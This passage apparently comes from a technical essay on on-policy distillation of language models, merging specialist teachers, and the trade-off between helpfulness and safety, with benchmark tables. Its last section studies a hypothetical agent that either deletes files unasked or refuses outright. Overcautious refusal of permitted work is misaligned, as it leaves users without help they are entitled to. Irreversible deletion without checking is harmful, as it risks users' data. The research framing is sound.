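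None of these measures shows how much exposure bias harms the finished answers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) comes closer by comparing two training runs with the same 25,600 prompts in the same order, the same specialised teachers and the same loss. One run trained the student on its own responses, and the other on responses the teachers had written beforehand. After 50 updates, the average benchmark scores were 69.8 and 68.6 respectively. Training on the student's own states therefore raised the average by 1.2 points, a real but modest gain from a short run.

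### On-policy distillation step by step

The first of those two runs used on-policy distillation, which addresses exposure bias by training the student in the states it reaches itself. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The student generates an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer in a single pass, which gives its probability for each token the student chose.
3. Each token gets a score, $A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi_S(y_t\mid c_t)$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ the student, $y_t$ the token and $c_t$ the prompt and text before it.
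4. An update raises the student's probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers it for tokens with negative ones.
5. The updated student generates new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is −3.4.

On-policy distillation is close to DAgger, with a model as the expert. Song and Zheng (2026) make this comparison in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* and explain where it weakens. DAgger's expert gives the right action, whereas the teacher's score covers only the token the student chose. If the student gives almost no probability to the teacher's preferred token, lowering the probability of the chosen token does little to raise that of the preferred one. Scoring the whole vocabulary avoids this problem but takes more computation.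 The teacher may also give poor guidance after a mistake it would never have made, so the benefit still depends on an expert that can recover. DAgger also keeps all its old data, while strict on-policy distillation uses only the current student's answers.

On-policy distillation is also a form of occupancy matching. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between student and teacher is a sum over tokens, and

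$$\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_T)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_S}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid c_t)\big),$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the distributions of complete answers. The left side compares whole answers, as occupancy matching does. The right side compares single decisions in the student's own states, as DAgger does. Both are zero for the same policies, but the training updates can differ. Song and Zheng note that some methods count a token's effect on later states, while others treat the states as given and correct each token separately. Neither kind needs GAIL's discriminator, because the teacher's probabilities are available directly.

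### From one teacher to a team of specialists

Agarwal and colleagues named the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). According to Song and Zheng, Agarwal's version lets the developer vary both the share of student-written text and the divergence. By 2026, several laboratories were using on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. They typically use reinforcement learning to train copies of one model, each in a different domain, and then distil them into a single student by sending each prompt to the teacher for its domain.

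*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this procedure with experts in mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, which scored the full vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists that scored only the student's chosen tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) distilled only the Super model this way, and sent prompts outside every specialist's domain to a frozen copy of the student's starting version. This guards against new teachers eroding what the student already knows, a risk that *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) points out.

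*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, gives scores for the student and its best teacher on each benchmark. The table shows four of the twelve benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
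| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched its teacher in mathematics and nearly matched it in software repair, but it gained only about a third of the web-research specialist's advantage. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own starting version, so by falling short of it the student lost ability it already had.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the method, lists results for the same model only where the teacher was trained by reinforcement learning. It therefore omits the two largest losses, and the largest it includes is 2.2 points, in instruction following. The web-research teacher was trained by supervised fine-tuning. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) remark in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that students often fail to recover the full performance of such teachers in large-scale training.

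Ma and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, with specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On their scale, 0 is the starting model's level and 1 is the specialists' level.

| Method of combining the specialists' skills | Score |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from all three | 0.937 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 0.882 |
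| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.857 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.824 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.328 |

Exposure bias would predict the difference of 0.11 between on-policy distillation and fine-tuning on the same teachers' answers. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found the reverse when the teachers were much larger than the student. On a group of agent tasks, a student with 1.7 billion parameters recovered 99.3 per cent of its 8-billion-parameter teachers' performance by supervised fine-tuning, but only 73.3 per cent by on-policy distillation. However, the fine-tuned student lost 14.8 points on tasks outside its training domains, while the student trained by on-policy distillation lost 3.3. When the teachers were the same size as the student, the two methods recovered similar shares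 of the teachers' performance. Cloning is therefore not always worse for learning the target task, even when the answers are long.

### Why students lose part of their teachers' skills

If a policy has a separate table entry for every state, sending each prompt to one teacher prevents averaging, since no prompt has two conflicting targets. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one domain also changes its behaviour in the others.

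Li and colleagues demonstrated this with two 1.5-billion-parameter teachers, one stronger in mathematics and the other in science and instruction following. They kept the total number of prompts fixed and varied each teacher's share. As the mathematics teacher's share grew, the student's scores in science, coding and instruction following fell towards that teacher's lower level. When they swapped the teachers' domains, the scores still moved towards those of whichever teacher had more prompts, an effect they call a seesaw. This only loosely resembles the weighted mean that pooled cloning produces. In the first arrangement, the student's average in mathematics only ranged from 25.1 to 27.1 per cent, and the highest score didn't come from the mathematics teacher's largest share.

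Students can also lose skills when they learn from several teachers. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) distilled specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following into a student with 3 billion parameters. The plain method recovered only 35.6 per cent of the specialists' advantage over the starting model. Three separate students, each with one teacher, together recovered 88.0 per cent, so most of the loss came from combining the teachers.

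The main cause was answer length. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3 per cent of the total but supplied only 0.99 per cent of the training tokens, because their answers averaged 409 tokens, while mathematics and coding answers averaged about 10,500. Gao and colleagues gave the three domains equal weight, shifted weight during training towards domains where the student was still far from its teacher, and recomputed the student's probabilities before every update. With all three changes, the student recovered 83.4 per cent.

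Gao and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the teachers was the cause. All three teachers scored every token the student wrote, and the highest probability was more than 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62 per cent of tokens. These tokens, the counterpart of divergent states, are rare, although the rate of 0.31 per cent in mathematics is still about 33 tokens in an average answer. Leaving the most disputed tokens out of training lowered the overall score by 0.52 to 0.75 points. Averaging the teachers' log-probabilities wherever they roughly agreed lowered it by 0.83 points. They conclude that disagreement probably isn't the main bottleneck, and their results don't support averaging as a remedy.

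Better weighting of the teachers can recover much of the performance a student loses. *Nash-MOPD* (2026) adjusts the trade-off between tasks during training. Its student closed 98.4 per cent of the gap to its mathematics teacher on one benchmark, compared with 67.0 per cent under fixed weights. In *Distill What You Trust*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use no domain labels and instead weight the teachers at each token by how much specialised training changed each teacher's preferences at that token. Their student closed 91.5 and 98.0 per cent of the gap to correctly assigned teachers on two datasets, while the best earlier method without labels closed about 54 per cent on both.

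These experiments show that one student can keep most of its teachers' skills, though seldom all of them. They don't test the theory of dominated averages, because the teachers have different but compatible skills, such as solving equations and following instructions, rather than conflicting aims.

### Helpfulness against caution

A direct test would need two groups of annotators with opposite priorities to answer the same prompts. Researchers would fine-tune one model on the merged answers and one on each group's answers, then score all three on both objectives. Few such experiments seem to have been published, so the prediction for supervised fine-tuning rests mainly on theory.

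Suppose a user asks an agent to delete files to free up disk space. Half the annotators delete files immediately, which scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and the other half refuse, which scores 0 and 3. A model that clones the merged data averages 1.5 and 2. Listing the largest files and asking which ones to delete might score 2.5 and 2.8. This beats the clone's average on both objectives, but no annotator demonstrated it.

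The closest experiment, in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), uses a different training method. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts by 27 language models at 144 simulated tasks, including a request to free up disk space. Two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored every attempt from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and, separately, for safety. Plaut then trained four open models by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two attempts. Some models trained on the safety scores, some on the helpfulness scores, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of the two. Each trained model then attempted 72 tasks that it hadn't trained on, and whichever of the two scoring models had not supplied its training scores judged the results.

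Across all these training schemes, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77 per cent of the variation. Training on both scores together only produced another point on that line. Yet the training data contained strategies that did well on both, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options. The two scores were also almost uncorrelated in that data, which suggests that the tasks don't force such a steep trade-off.

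This failure occurred even though the joint training favoured balanced behaviour. An attempt counted as the better of a pair only if its average score was at least 2 points higher, so its average was at least 2 and neither of its scores could be 0. Cloning averaged behaviour can't explain the result, because the training used scores and comparisons. The result could reflect the limits of the four models or of the training method, and Plaut notes that methods designed for several objectives may do better. The order of training also mattered. Models trained on safety first kept 84 per cent of the safety gain after further training on helpfulness, so the later training didn't simply pull them to the midpoint between the two aims.

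Similar tensions appear in reward models, which score answers during training rather than write them. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, and found that joint training created tension within a single model. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), the developer sets the weights of the two objectives. In one example, a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a request for explicit content, while one trained with equal weights declined but offered a romantic scene. The second answer is a compromise within a single response, but a few chosen examples can't show whether such answers lie on the Pareto front.

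*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) tries to supply the compromise that the original data lack. Models, each trained on a single objective, review existing answers, and the method uses these reviews to produce revised answers. It then ranks the old and revised answers, keeps those that count as Pareto-optimal and fine-tunes on them. This yielded 2,102 answers from 10,000 examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. Cloning these answers avoids imitating the average of the original annotators, but their quality depends on the reviews and scores used to select them.
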